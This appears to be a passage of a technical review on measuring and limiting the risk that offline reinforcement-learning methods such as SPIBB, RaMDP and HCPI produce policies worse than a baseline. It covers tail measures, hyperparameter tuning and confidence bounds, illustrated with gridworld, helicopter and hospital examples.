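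Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and repeatedly drew smaller sets from those runs. Estimating the median score over games took 50 to 100 runs, but they note that most researchers can manage only 3 to 10 per task. They therefore recommend bootstrap intervals that resample within each task and pool all tasks. These intervals were reliable from about ten runs per task, but too narrow with three. Unlike Chan and colleagues, they advise against significance tests, partly because readers tend to take "no significant difference" as evidence that there is none. This is a good reason to prefer intervals for degradation rates, since with 20 runs per method even a large difference can fail to reach significance.

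Two of their other recommendations have opposite effects on the tail. The performance profile shows the share of runs above each score, which is the cumulative curve F turned upside down, and keeps the tail fully visible. The interquartile mean drops the best and worst quarter of runs and averages the rest, which removes the tail by design. For the three invented methods, it would be 0.46 for A, 0.455 for B and 0.416 for C. This ranks A first and C last, even though A degrades in 15% of runs and C never does.

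*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* makes the same objection, based on failures in its own experiments. In nearly every environment it tested, a few DQN agents failed catastrophically. In one task, some learned to jump off a cliff at the start of every episode. Dropping such runs hides a flaw in the algorithm. The paper accepts the interquartile mean for its original purpose, which was to summarize results across large collections of games, where a few trivial or impossible games would otherwise dominate the average.

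Recent work has mostly raised the number of seeds a little. Tomilin and colleagues chose ten after finding that the interval for the average narrows from about 90% of the average at two seeds to 22% at five, and only slowly after that. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) also arrives at a minimum of ten, for the average score of a language model on a mathematics test. *ACSAC* (2026), which starts from offline data and then continues training by interaction, went from four seeds to eight, and its average success rates changed by at most one percentage point. The averages therefore look stable, but there is still a 43% chance that none of eight runs falls in the worst tenth. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) makes no claim about how much results vary between seeds because it uses only eight.

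### When each run takes hours

A team that has the compute to train a deep network 100 times and can generate new logs from a simulator should train once on each of 100 datasets. It can then report the degradation rate with its exact interval, the 10th percentile with the 5th and 17th worst runs as the limits of its interval, and the 10%-CVaR with a note that it averages ten runs. It shouldn't report a 1st percentile or a 1%-CVaR. The lowest result is still worth publishing as "the worst of 100 runs", since that describes only what the team observed.

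With 20 runs or fewer, even an estimate of the 10th percentile is very unreliable. It is more informative to plot every run beside the baseline and report how many did worse than it, with a confidence interval.

It is easier to reject a method after a few runs than to show that it is safe enough. Three degradations in ten runs put the true rate at 7% or more, so a hospital that tolerates 1% can reject the method without more runs. Showing that a method meets the 1% limit takes at least 299 runs with no degradations.

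If a team needs an estimate at the 1% level but can't do enough runs, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* advises running a different experiment that the team can do properly. For offline policy improvement, that could be a small MDP like the gridworld, where 100,000 repetitions are feasible. A small problem can show whether a method's safety rule prevents rare collapses, but a neural network may add failures that only the larger experiment can reveal.

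## What published comparisons found when the tail was reported beside the average

In offline policy improvement, the practice of plotting the worst runs beside the average goes back to the SPIBB experiments of Laroche and colleagues. Later papers do the same but use different tail measures, and sometimes take the tail over something other than runs, so their figures can't be compared directly.

| Experiment | Tail measure | Taken over |
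|---|---|---|
| Laroche and colleagues, gridworld | 10%-, 1%- and 0.1%-CVaR | 100,000 logs from one environment |
| The same, random problems | 10%- and 1%-CVaR | 100,000 draws of environment, baseline and log |
| The same, helicopter | 10%-CVaR | 20 logs, 15 trainings on each |
| Nadjahi and colleagues, random problems | 1%- and 0.1%-CVaR | 100,000 draws of environment, baseline and log |
| The same, helicopter | 10%-CVaR | 20 logs, 15 trainings on each |
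| Simão and colleagues, random problems | 1st percentile | 250,000 draws of environment, baseline and log |
| The same, helicopter | 10th and 1st percentile | 1,000 logs per method |
| Swazinna and colleagues, industrial benchmark | 10th percentile | Late checkpoints from five seeds on one fixed log |
| Engelen and colleagues, five small environments | 10%- and 1%-CVaR | 1,024 repetitions with new logs |

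Only the tail on the industrial benchmark leaves out the luck of the log.

### Good averages with catastrophic runs behind them

In the gridworld, Laroche and colleagues compared both versions of SPIBB with Basic RL, HCPI and two methods that limit the risk from scarce data in other ways. Robust MDP selects the policy with the best worst-case performance across all environments compatible with the log. RaMDP (reward-adjusted MDP) subtracts κ/√n from the estimated reward of an action logged n times. With κ = 0.003, the reduction is 0.003 for an action logged once and 0.0003 for one logged a hundred times.

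RaMDP and the relaxed SPIBB variant had the best averages, with strict SPIBB not far behind. The averages gave no reason to prefer relaxed SPIBB to RaMDP, but the 1%-CVaR did, because on small logs RaMDP had some catastrophic runs while relaxed SPIBB stayed above the baseline. Strict SPIBB did slightly worse than the relaxed variant and fell below the baseline only with a low threshold and logs of ten trajectories. HCPI was nearly safe, but it improved little on small logs.

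Basic RL beat the baseline on average but failed badly at the 1%-CVaR, sometimes even on very large logs. Its average also didn't rise steadily with more data. The cause is again the actions with only one or two logged attempts. A longer log can be worse than a short one, probably because Basic RL started every action missing from the log at the lowest possible value and so avoided it. Suppose the baseline passes through a cell once per trajectory and takes a bad action there 1% of the time. The chance that the log contains exactly one attempt at that action is 9% with ten trajectories, 37% with a hundred and almost zero with a thousand, so a single misleading attempt is most likely with a medium-sized log.

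Robust MDP, which is designed to be cautious, had a 1%-CVaR too low to fit on the graph. It looks for the policy that does best in the worst possible environment, but that policy can still do far worse than the baseline in the real one. In this comparison, its policies ignored the goal because the cells near it were too uncertain, and stayed in the middle of the grid, where the log had the most data and the reward was known to be zero.

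Robust MDP and RaMDP both include a safety test that returns the baseline when the evidence is weak. In these experiments the test returned the baseline every time, and for Robust MDP it would have done so for any log under 50,000 trajectories. Laroche and colleagues therefore plotted both methods with the test switched off, and the catastrophic runs come from these versions. With the test on, both methods would have had a degradation rate of zero and a probability of improvement of zero.

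### How the quality of the baseline changes the ranking

The second benchmark of Laroche and colleagues generates random problems with four actions per state. Each action can lead to four states, and the goal is the state hardest to reach. The main text gives 50 states and the appendix 25, but Nadjahi and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the first paper, state that both papers used 50. A parameter η places the baseline between a random policy (η = 0) and the optimal policy (η = 1).

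With a weak baseline, at η = 0.1, Basic RL and RaMDP had the best averages and were also the safest. SPIBB was too cautious on small logs and caught up on larger ones. With a strong baseline, at η = 0.9, relaxed SPIBB had the best average, followed by RaMDP, then strict SPIBB, with Basic RL close behind. At the 1%-CVaR, every method except the two SPIBB versions failed. Across the whole range of η, RaMDP was unsafe wherever the baseline was strong or the log was small. Relaxed SPIBB was safe throughout, except that it became slightly unsafe at η = 0.9 when its threshold was too low.

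An experimenter who tested only weak baselines could conclude that safety constraints reduce performance without any benefit. This matters in practice because the baseline in a hospital or power plant is usually a policy people have refined for years.

The failures at η = 0.9 are real losses, since normalization never changes the sign of a result. But a higher η means a stronger baseline, which leaves less room for improvement. A strong baseline also concentrates on a few actions, so its log covers the others thinly and is worse for learning than the log of a weak baseline, which spreads its choices.

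Another gridworld experiment helps to separate the effect of coverage from that of room for improvement. Laroche and colleagues kept the environment and the baseline, so the room for improvement was unchanged, but collected the logs with a policy that chose actions at random. Basic RL was now safe from 100 trajectories onward, and its average no longer dipped as the logs grew. RaMDP lost its advantage over Basic RL. Coverage therefore seems to account for much of the danger, although the random policy also took longer to reach the goal, so 100 of its trajectories contained more data than 100 of the baseline's.

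SPIBB still did best with these logs, but it was not completely safe when the threshold was 10 or lower and the log had 20 trajectories or fewer. The relaxed variant no longer outperformed the strict one. Dropping rarely seen actions that look bad helps when the policy that collected the data tends to choose better actions than average, which a random policy does not.

### A threshold that is enough for the average but too low for the tail

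In the helicopter task, Laroche and colleagues varied the threshold N∧ of SPIBB-DQN, the neural-network version of SPIBB, on logs of 10,000 to 30,000 transitions. With N∧ = 0 the method is ordinary DQN, which was worse than the baseline on average and had the lowest possible 10%-CVaR, −1. The average was clearly above the baseline's from N∧ = 1 upward, but the 10%-CVaR was clearly above it only from N∧ = 8. A developer who looked only at averages could therefore have chosen a threshold of 2 or 3, which did not clearly improve the tail.

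The threshold of 8 doesn't carry over to other experiments. Positions and speeds are continuous, so the same state practically never occurs twice, and the method adds up similarities instead of counting repeats. Each logged use of the action contributes 1 minus the distance between its state and the current one, or nothing if they are more than 1 apart. Nadjahi and colleagues later multiplied the distance by five, so that only states within 0.2 contribute. The same log then gives much smaller counts, so a threshold of 3 in the later experiments may require more data than 8 did in the first.

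Laroche and colleagues also varied the random noise in the helicopter's movements while keeping the baseline policy the same. With less noise, the baseline performed better and was harder to improve on, so SPIBB-DQN offered a smaller gain. With more noise, any policy had difficulty aiming at the goal, but SPIBB-DQN still improved on the baseline safely.

### A softer constraint

SPIBB either frees an action completely or leaves its probability alone. Soft-SPIBB, the method of Nadjahi and colleagues, gives each state a budget ε for changes instead:

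sum over actions of e(action) × |new probability − baseline probability| ≤ ε

The error term e grows as the data get thinner, and in the helicopter task it is 1/√n for an action with a count of n. The changes in probability, weighted by e, can total at most ε, and one setting used for logs of 10,000 transitions was ε = 0.6. Moving a probability p from an action with a count of 100 to one with a count of 1 gives a weighted change of 0.1p + 1p, so at most 0.55 can move. Between two actions with counts of 100, the weighted change is 0.2p, so all of the probability can move. Strict SPIBB with a threshold of 3 would rule out the first move.

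On random problems with η = 0.9, Basic RL and RaMDP had the highest averages but failed at the 1%-CVaR. The fast, approximate version of Soft-SPIBB beat SPIBB on both measures. Its 0.1%-CVaR, the average of the worst 100 runs, was slightly unsafe only with the strongest baseline and fewer than 20 trajectories. In a separate search over RaMDP's settings at η = 0.9, its 0.1%-CVaR was below the baseline almost everywhere. An exact version of Soft-SPIBB had a slightly better average than the approximate one and a slightly worse tail.

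The averages differ from those in the earlier experiment with η = 0.9, where Basic RL came last of four, because Nadjahi and colleagues changed the problems. After building the baseline, they added a second goal, easier to reach than the first, to show that Soft-SPIBB is less conservative than SPIBB. The baseline doesn't take the new goal into account, so there is more room for improvement than η = 0.9 suggests, which favors less conservative methods. The result is still valid, but it applies to a baseline that ignores an easier goal.

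For the helicopter there are exact figures. Each cell gives the average and then the 10%-CVaR; the baseline scored 2.30 and 1.59.

| Transitions | Soft-SPIBB | SPIBB | RaMDP | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.72 / 1.88 | 2.74 / 1.91 | – | −0.91 / −1.00 |
| 3,000 | 3.23 / 2.38 | 3.19 / 2.37 | 0.85 / −0.70 | −0.72 / −1.00 |
| 6,000 | 3.39 / 2.54 | 3.30 / 2.41 | – | 0.07 / −1.00 |
| 10,000 | 3.61 / 2.69 | 3.39 / 2.46 | 3.21 / 1.65 | 0.22 / −1.00 |

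With 10,000 transitions, RaMDP's average is only 0.18 below SPIBB's, but its 10%-CVaR is 0.81 below. RaMDP's 10%-CVaR of 1.65 is above the baseline's CVaR of 1.59 but far below the baseline's average of 2.30, so whether RaMDP counts as safe depends on which baseline figure a reader uses.

As in the first helicopter experiments, the distance between the baseline's two figures, here 0.71, is measurement noise. Nadjahi and colleagues tested each policy for 1,000 steps, a tenth as many as in the first paper. If performance and noise are roughly normal, and the noise is about equal for every policy, a reader can remove it:

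true distance = √(measured distance² − 0.71²)

For RaMDP, the measured gap between the average and the CVaR is 1.56, but the true gap is about 1.39. This puts the corrected CVaR at 1.8, still well below the baseline of 2.30. For SPIBB with 1,000 transitions, the table shows a CVaR of only 1.91, but the corrected value is about 2.3, level with the baseline. RaMDP's runs are probably further from a normal distribution than SPIBB's, so its corrected CVaR is a rougher estimate.

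### When the baseline has to be estimated

SPIBB requires the baseline's action probabilities. A hospital has records of what its clinicians did but not the probabilities of their choices, so it would have to estimate the baseline from the log. Simão and colleagues tested this on the helicopter task with two kinds of estimate, one from a neural network trained to predict the logged action and the other from the same similarity counts that SPIBB uses. The table shows the methods that had no access to the true baseline, with logs of 10,000 transitions. The true baseline averages 2.27.

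| Method | Probability of improvement | Average | 10th percentile | 1st percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, neural copy | 97.3% | 2.97 | 2.61 | 2.15 |
| SPIBB, count-based copy | 93.0% | 2.75 | 2.37 | 1.75 |
| Soft-SPIBB, neural copy | 99.6% | 3.30 | 2.93 | 2.47 |
| Soft-SPIBB, count-based copy | 98.0% | 3.45 | 2.93 | 2.09 |
| RaMDP | 87.6% | 3.16 | 2.13 | 0.23 |
| Double-DQN | 7.6% | 0.25 | −0.97 | −1.00 |

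RaMDP beats SPIBB with the neural copy by 0.19 on average but trails it by 1.92 at the 1st percentile, so choosing by the average alone would favor the riskier method.

In the two Soft-SPIBB rows, the count-based copy has the better average and the 10th percentiles are equal, but at the 1st percentile the neural copy is above the baseline and the count-based copy is below it. Reporting only the average and the 10th percentile would have hidden this difference. A 1st percentile estimated from 1,000 runs is uncertain, but the improvement rates also favor the neural copy. About four runs in 1,000 failed to beat the baseline with the neural copy, compared with about 20 with the count-based one.

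With the true baseline, Soft-SPIBB averages 3.54 and has a 1st percentile of 2.82. Replacing the true baseline with the count-based copy lowers the average by 0.09 and the 1st percentile by 0.73. Using the neural copy instead lowers them by 0.24 and 0.35.

The copies of the baseline perform poorly, with the neural copy averaging 1.88 and the count-based copy 1.26. A method that falls back on its copy therefore does worse than the policy now in use, whereas falling back on that policy itself would have produced a tie. With only 3,000 transitions, this effect appears in every row. SPIBB with the neural copy improved on the baseline in 58% of runs, and Soft-SPIBB with the count-based copy, the best of the group, did so in 79%, compared with 0.6% for RaMDP.

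Simão and colleagues found that on random problems with η = 0.9, Soft-SPIBB did better on average with an estimated baseline than with the true one, and SPIBB did slightly better. They suggest that errors in the estimate sometimes give a good action more weight, which the new policy exploits, and sometimes a bad one, in which case the new policy avoids that state. But with small logs, the 1st percentile of SPIBB with an estimated baseline was close to that of the estimated baseline itself, which was well below the true baseline. The gap to SPIBB with the true baseline closed at around 100 trajectories. RaMDP and Basic RL had high averages, but their 1st percentiles were much worse than the estimated baseline's, so on an unlucky log, imitating the old policy was safer than trying to optimize it without a constraint.

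### Ten percent of late checkpoints

Swazinna and colleagues compared nine methods on the 16 fixed logs from their simulated plant. WSBC or MOOSE, which both learn a model of the plant and plan with it directly, had the best 10th percentile on 13 of the logs. Methods that use a learned model only to produce extra training data did much worse. One of them, MOReL, scored about −327 on nearly every log that contained some random actions, even when a near-optimal controller had collected the data. On the logs from that controller in which a fifth of the actions were random, most other methods scored between −58 and −65. MOReL's policies drove the plant to the outer edge of its settings, a region mostly absent from the training data.

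The results table lists neither averages nor the baselines' own performance, so readers can use it to rank methods by their tails, but not to see how far each tail lies below the average or how often a method does worse than the baseline. On the logs from the near-optimal controller, MOReL's −327 is almost certainly worse than the baseline, because methods that stay close to the logged actions score about −60 there, but readers can't tell in closer cases. WSBC and MOOSE also come from the same research group, which took their figures from its own earlier papers, so an independent replication would be useful.

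As in the gridworld, the effect of coverage depended on the baseline. When a bad controller collected the data, more random actions usually helped a great deal, because a log from a bad controller that never varies its behaviour contains little evidence about better actions. MOOSE, for example, rose from −311 with no random actions to −71 with 80%. With the near-optimal controller, the same change lowered MOOSE slightly, from −59.8 to −62.7. The benefit also depended on the method. CQL, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the log, barely improved on the bad controller's data, from −292 with no random actions to −272 with 80%.

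### More efficient methods and their tails

SPIBB needs a lot of data before it changes the policy, and recent work tries to reduce this. Engelen and colleagues use known similarities between parts of the environment to pool data. If ten actions have the same slip probability and each appears 20 times in the log, their method counts 200 attempts for each action. With a threshold of 200, it can change the policy for all ten, whereas ordinary SPIBB would keep the baseline. In the gridworld and in a rock-paper-scissors game against a biased opponent, pooling reached the same performance with less than a hundredth of the data.

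The 10%- and 1%-CVaR show that in three of the five environments (a taxi task, a resource-gathering task and rock-paper-scissors) some runs ended below the baseline, and that these losses were more severe with pooling than with ordinary SPIBB. Engelen and colleagues explain that with pooling, one wrong estimate affects many actions at once. Ordinary SPIBB would need ten separate errors to go wrong in ten places. The paper argues elsewhere that pooling is guaranteed to do at least as well as ordinary SPIBB, but its own CVaR curves show that this doesn't hold for the worst runs. Raising the threshold to 1,000 in rock-paper-scissors suppressed the losses and kept the gain in efficiency. The 1%-CVaR averages only about ten runs out of 1,024, so small differences between those curves mean little.

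A second technique in the same paper avoids this trade-off by deleting some actions before learning starts. If an action's best possible outcome is worse than what the agent can guarantee without it, no optimal policy will use that action, whatever the probabilities are. Deleting such actions helped in the taxi task and in Pac-Man. It had no effect in the other three environments, where the technique found no actions to delete.

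Galesloot and colleagues use a shield to restrict the learner's actions. Given the logged data and a list of unsafe and target states, the shield computes each action's chance of reaching a target without passing through an unsafe state, assuming the least favourable transition probabilities compatible with the data. It blocks actions for which this chance is too low, and SPIBB chooses among the rest. On four benchmarks, shielding improved both average and worst-case performance over ordinary SPIBB in most cases, particularly with little data.

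Here the tail and the average improved together, which is plausible when the shield removes actions that are bad regardless of the log. But part of the gain may come from information that SPIBB lacks, since someone has to give the shield a list of unsafe states and of possible transitions. "Worst-case" also has two meanings in this work. The shield is computed for the worst environment compatible with one log, while a 1%-CVaR like those above measures performance on the worst logs from one environment. A method can be robust in the first sense and still have a poor tail in the second, as Robust MDP did in the gridworld.

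### Settings chosen on the runs that were scored

Nearly all of these methods require someone to choose a setting that controls their caution. Laroche and colleagues tried 21 values of κ for RaMDP and ten values of δ for HCPI. Their published procedure trains a policy for every setting within each repetition, and the main text shows the best performance they found. They therefore appear to have chosen the setting using the same runs they used to score it.

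Reporting the best setting, like reporting the best checkpoint, makes results look better than they are. If ten settings all have a true degradation rate of 5% and an experimenter tests each on its own 100 runs, the lowest observed rate will be about 2% on average. The effect is smaller when all settings share the same logs, and it is negligible with 100,000 runs. It could matter in the helicopter task, where the 10%-CVaR averages 30 runs from at most 20 logs.

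More runs don't solve the problem of choosing κ for RaMDP, which worked in the gridworld only near κ = 0.003. At 0.002 it behaved like Basic RL, and at 0.004 it avoided uncertainty too strongly to approach the goal. Laroche and colleagues could find the narrow range between because they could measure every policy in the true environment. An operator with one log can't do this, and a guess that is off by a third leads to one failure or the other. RaMDP's published tail results therefore apply to an operator who already knows the right κ, and the risk for everyone else is higher.

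HCPI's setting raises a similar doubt. The method is named for high confidence, but the reported δ of 0.9 corresponds to a confidence of only 10%. Laroche and colleagues chose 0.9 as the best compromise because δ = 1 gave a better average but was very unsafe on small logs. An operator who set δ to 0.05 for high confidence would have seen fewer changes to the policy and presumably fewer degradations.

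Tuning can also be unfair to a competitor. In the first helicopter experiments, Laroche and colleagues tried values of κ up to 0.1 and found that RaMDP stayed far below the baseline. Simão and colleagues, building on the later search by Nadjahi and colleagues, used κ = 1 for logs of 10,000 transitions, and RaMDP then averaged 3.16 against the baseline's 2.27. The later similarity counts are also smaller, which increases the penalty for any given κ, so the first search probably stopped much too early. It badly underrated RaMDP's average, although the tail remained poor even with the better setting. Nadjahi and colleagues say they ran SPIBB with a threshold of 10 on random problems because it seemed the best compromise and because Soft-SPIBB beat SPIBB on both average and safety at that setting. The second reason should play no part in choosing a competitor's setting.

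The simplest precaution is to choose settings on one group of runs and report results from another. In the gridworld, Laroche and colleagues could have used 10,000 runs to choose settings and kept 90,000 to report results, with hardly any loss of precision. The experimenter should also decide in advance which measure to maximize, because the setting with the best average often doesn't have the best 1%-CVaR, and tune every method with equal effort.

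Tuning on fresh runs from the same environment still uses knowledge that an operator won't have. To measure the operator's risk, the experimenter has to treat the choice of κ or N∧ as part of the method. In each run, the method receives one log, chooses the setting from that log alone and returns a policy for the experimenter to score. The tail then includes the results of bad choices. Carrying a setting over from other environments is a simpler test of the same kind. Laroche and colleagues did this in effect when they reused κ = 0.003 on the random problems, where RaMDP's failures were much more obvious than in the gridworld.

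If neither is practical, a paper can show the tail for the whole range of settings, as Laroche and colleagues did for N∧. An operator can then see how far off a guess can be before the method becomes dangerous. For SPIBB in the gridworld, a threshold that is too high mostly just reduces the improvement, so an operator in doubt can err upward. RaMDP has no safe direction to err in, because a κ that is too high produces a policy that never tries to reach the goal.

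## Estimating the risk when only one logged dataset exists

Every measure so far requires an experimenter to draw new logs and score each trained policy in the true environment. A hospital has only one set of records, and nobody knows how a policy trained on them performs until it is used to treat patients.

With only one log, the hospital has to estimate the risk indirectly. It can reweight the old episodes to resemble those of the new policy, fit a model to the log and use it as a simulator, or test its procedure on other problems where the true results are known. The first two methods are less reliable where the log has little data, which is also where bad policies tend to come from.

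### One candidate, one test

HCPI, the method of Thomas and colleagues, reweights old episodes and needs no model of the environment. It has five steps:

1. Put a fifth of the logged episodes in a search set and the rest in a test set.
2. Using only the search set, look for the policy with the highest estimated performance among those that seem likely to pass the coming test.
3. Multiply the return of each test episode by an importance weight.
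4. Compute a lower confidence bound, at confidence 1 − δ, on the average of these products.
5. Release the candidate if the bound reaches the baseline's performance. Otherwise keep the baseline.

The importance weight compares how likely the two policies are to take the logged actions:

weight = product over all steps of (new policy's probability of the logged action / baseline's probability of it)

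Importance sampling weights each logged episode by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the baseline, so an episode that the new policy would produce twice as often counts double. The average weighted return is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's performance, provided that the baseline has some chance of taking each action the new policy might take.

The importance weight is a product of per-step probability ratios, so its variance can grow quickly with episode length. For example, with two actions per state, a baseline might choose each half the time while a new policy chooses one of them 90% of the time. If the baseline made the new policy's preferred choice in all ten steps of an episode, the weight is 1.8^10, or about 357, but only about one episode in 1,024 has that weight. By the usual formula, 1,000 logged episodes have an effective sample size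 of about seven. With 20 steps, it takes about 20,000 logged episodes to reach an effective sample size of one.

Thomas and colleagues offer three ways to compute the bound in step 4. The most cautious is a concentration inequality, which caps each weighted return X at a value c:

average of min(X, c) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1)) − s √(2 ln(2/δ) / m)

Here m is the number of test episodes and s is the standard deviation of the capped values. The algorithm picks the cap c using a twentieth of the test set. HCPI scales returns to lie between 0 and 1, so capping can only lower the average and the bound stays valid. Student's t-test subtracts much less from the average, about 1.65 s/√m for a large sample at δ = 0.05, but assumes that the average is normally distributed. The third method, the BCa bootstrap, resamples the weighted returns 2,000 times and corrects for bias and skewness.

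With the invented values s = 1 and c = 10, and 1,000 test episodes, the concentration inequality subtracts 0.17 from the estimate and the t-test subtracts 0.05. The best policy in the gridworld is only 0.2 better than the baseline, so almost no policy except the optimal one could pass with the concentration inequality. With 100 episodes, the concentration inequality subtracts 1.14, which is more than the whole range of returns.

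To compare error rates, Thomas and colleagues ran 100,000 trials in which they drew samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a skewed (gamma) distribution and computed 95% lower bounds on its mean. A bound is an error if it is above the true mean.

| Bound | Assumption | Error rate (limit 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration inequality | Independent values, none negative | 0 at every sample size |
| t-test | Normally distributed average | Below 5% in small samples, approaching 5% in large ones |
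| Bootstrap | The sample represents the distribution well | About 5% at every sample size |

An error rate of zero is a sign of wasted data. In Mountain Car, the bootstrap version found improvements with as few as 50 episodes. The version using the concentration inequality needed 900, or 400 when the search could move only part of the way from the baseline. With a limit of one half, for example, if the baseline takes an action 40% of the time, the new policy must take it between 20% and 70% of the time.

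The bootstrap may perform worse on a real log than it does in the simulation. The simulation's gamma distribution has a skewness of 1.4 (a symmetric distribution has 0), but the weights in the ten-step example have a skewness of 27. A test set can easily miss the rare episodes that dominate the average.

HCPI's error rates in its case studies were far below the permitted 5%. They were zero in a small gridworld and a digital marketing task, and under 0.6% in Mountain Car. However, the marketing task was repeated only ten times, so its true error rate could be as high as 26%.

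### Reading a pass and a failure

δ limits bad releases as a share of all logs, not of released policies, so passing the test at δ = 0.05 doesn't mean that a candidate is better than the baseline with 95% probability. The probability is lower when the search rarely finds better policies. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates, each from its own log, are better than the baseline and half of them pass, while the other 900 are slightly worse and 5% of them pass. The operator then releases 50 good and 45 bad policies. Bad releases occur in 4.5% of logs, which is within the limit, but they make up 47% of the released policies.

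The weights give some warning of an unreliable estimate. Their expected value is exactly 1, so an average far from 1 means that the test set doesn't represent the new policy well. A single episode that supplies a large share of the total weight means the same thing.

If the new policy relies on actions the baseline never takes, the average weight falls below 1 and the estimate is too low, because the missing episodes count as zero return. HCPI then tends to keep the baseline, which is the safer mistake. A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights to reduce the variance. It loses this protection because the missing episodes then count as having the weighted average return of the few matching ones.

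Like SPIBB, HCPI needs the baseline's action probabilities, which a hospital has to estimate. It also assumes that the future resembles the log. If the hospital starts admitting sicker patients, the stated confidence no longer applies.

### Testing many candidates on the same data

Testing all twenty policies that a search turns up is riskier than testing one, even if testing only one seems wasteful, because each test has its own chance of a false pass. Thomas and colleagues point out that testing two policies and returning one that passes can raise the error rate from δ to 2δ. If twenty policies are all only just worse than the baseline and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false pass at δ = 5% is 64%. Tests on the same data are usually correlated, which lowers this figure by an amount nobody knows in advance.

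The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error level by the number of tests, as the abstaining learner described earlier does with its five candidates. With thousands of tests, the threshold for each becomes hard to meet. The text-message problem of Cho and colleagues has 2,949 candidates, two outcomes to check for each, and a permitted error of 10%, so a Bonferroni correction requires every estimate to clear its limit by about 4.1 standard errors. Splitting the data, as HCPI does, lowers this to 1.6 because only one candidate is tested, but the standard errors are larger, and the policy that looked best in one part of the data often looks worse in the other.

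SNPL searches and tests on the same data, and makes this legitimate by adding random noise to the search. The idea comes from differential privacy, where noise ensures that no single person's record can change the output much. A choice that hardly depends on any one record also can't fit the accidents of the data very closely. The method works as follows:

1. For each candidate, compute a lower bound on every outcome relative to its limit, and keep the worst of them.
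2. Add noise to this worst bound and to the pass mark of zero. If the candidate still passes, put it on a shortlist, which holds ten policies in the experiments.
3. Recompute the bounds for the shortlist without noise, at a slightly stricter error level.
4. Among the policies that pass on every outcome, return the one with the best estimated goal. If none passes, return the baseline.

With the noise setting used in the experiments, the error level in step 3 drops from 10% to about 8.1%. Spreading this over ten policies and two outcomes requires a margin of about 2.7 standard errors, and the test can use all the data. (The version for large samples needs a little less, since it takes the correlation between policies into account.)

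SNPL's advantage was largest where the effects were small relative to the noise in the data. With 1,000 observations and approximate bounds, it changed the policy about 30 percentage points more often than the best competitor, and it made no errors in any setting. On synthetic data with clearer effects, SNPL did worse than Bonferroni. With 500 candidates, it changed the policy in only 19% of runs, compared with 63% for Bonferroni, because the noise SNPL adds is mostly a hindrance when the good policies are already clear from the data.

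Cho and colleagues used most of their roughly 1.2 million records to construct the candidates, so "all the data" for selection and testing meant about 13,000 records. The method is also limited to problems with a single decision per person. Ten-step episodes would require far more noise, because the noise has to grow in proportion to the largest possible importance weight. That weight is 2 when the log assigns one of two treatments at random, but 1,024 after ten such choices.

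### Testing again as training continues

A team may also test one policy repeatedly while it trains. Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, propose a method for an operator who keeps receiving data from the old controller. In each round, the operator adds some of the new episodes to the training data, updates the policy, and tests it on the rest. If the lower bound on the policy's performance exceeds the baseline's average return, the operator deploys the policy.

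The lower bound on the policy's performance is the 100th lowest of 2,000 estimates, each computed from a resample of the test episodes. *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* by Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022), an earlier version of the work, acknowledges that such a bound can fail more often than the stated 5%. Every round uses fresh test data, because a policy tuned against old test data would gradually fit that data.

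Fresh data keep the error rate of each test near 5%, but the loop stops at the first pass. If the policy is always slightly worse than the baseline and each independent test has a 5% error rate, the chance of a false pass within ten rounds is 40%. The incremental version of HCPI has the same weakness because its guarantee also applies to each round separately. An operator who plans ten rounds and wants a total error rate of 5% should run each test at an error rate of 0.5%.

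The choice of estimator mattered more than the bootstrap in these experiments. In Mountain Car, each round had 20 training episodes and 280 test episodes, and Abdelwahed and colleagues averaged the results over 40 runs. Weighted importance sampling never detected that the new policies were better. A model-based estimator, which simulates the policy in a model fitted to the test data, detected it by the fourth round for one learning method. So did a doubly robust estimator, which starts from a model's value estimates and uses importance weights to correct their errors. Modeling was easy here because the reward and the end of the episode were known, so the model only had to predict the next state.

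The three estimators disagreed on hospital records of sepsis patients. The lower bound from weighted importance sampling stayed below the baseline, the model-based one showed no improvement, and the doubly robust one eventually passed. Abdelwahed and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't capture how patients' conditions change. They had too little data for fresh tests, so they reused one test set throughout, which they acknowledge creates a multiple-testing problem. No simulator could show which estimator was right. An operator who runs all three and believes the favorable one has in effect run three tests, so operators have to choose the estimator before seeing the results.

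### Resampling the log or drawing environments

A lower bound supports only a yes-or-no decision on whether to accept the new policy. Estimating the probability that it is worse than the baseline, or the 10th percentile of its gain, requires a collection of plausible environments in which to compare the two policies.

For a small MDP, Bayesian statistics provides one directly:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
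    for every state-action pair, draw transition probabilities from
        the Dirichlet distribution with (logged counts + prior counts)
    compute the performance of both policies in this environment
    record new policy minus baseline
report the share of negative differences
report the 10th and 1st percentile of the differences
```

A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to 1. The prior counts represent what the analyst believed before seeing the log. The share of negative differences is the posterior probability that this policy is worse than the baseline, given this log, which is close to what a hospital director wants to know. *Offline Policy Comparison with Confidence* (Koul, Phielipp and Fern, 2022) mentions a test of this kind by Sonabend-W and colleagues, limited to small state spaces.

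When states are continuous, analysts often use an ensemble instead of the posterior. They resample the log with replacement, train a model on each resampled log, simulate both policies in every model and count the models in which the new policy does better. Koul and colleagues tested ensembles of 100 neural networks on seven simulated control tasks. For each time horizon, ranging from 10 to 50 steps, they used up to 1,500 questions about which of two policies, possibly starting from different states, would collect more reward.

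On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the majority vote was wrong on 36–39% of the questions, compared with 50% for guessing. Koul and colleagues had already excluded the hardest questions by removing all pairs that differed by less than 10 points. An operator checking for a small degradation would need to compare pairs that close.

The vote shares were also little help in separating reliable answers from doubtful ones. In most tasks, more than half of the questions tied for the highest confidence value, so the analyst couldn't single out the safest tenth or even the safest half. The results for the robots barely depended on whether the log came from random or expert behaviour. Koul and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the models generalize in similar ways. A vote of 95 to 5 therefore can't be read as a 95% probability unless someone has checked it against known answers.

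### Where the log has no data

Resampling can fail when the log contains a single lucky record, such as the gridworld's one successful attempt at "left" beside the goal. About 37% of resampled logs omit this record, and the other 63% include it at least once. None contains a failed attempt, so every model with data on "left" estimates a 100% success rate, and the ensemble's estimates agree in favoring a bad policy.

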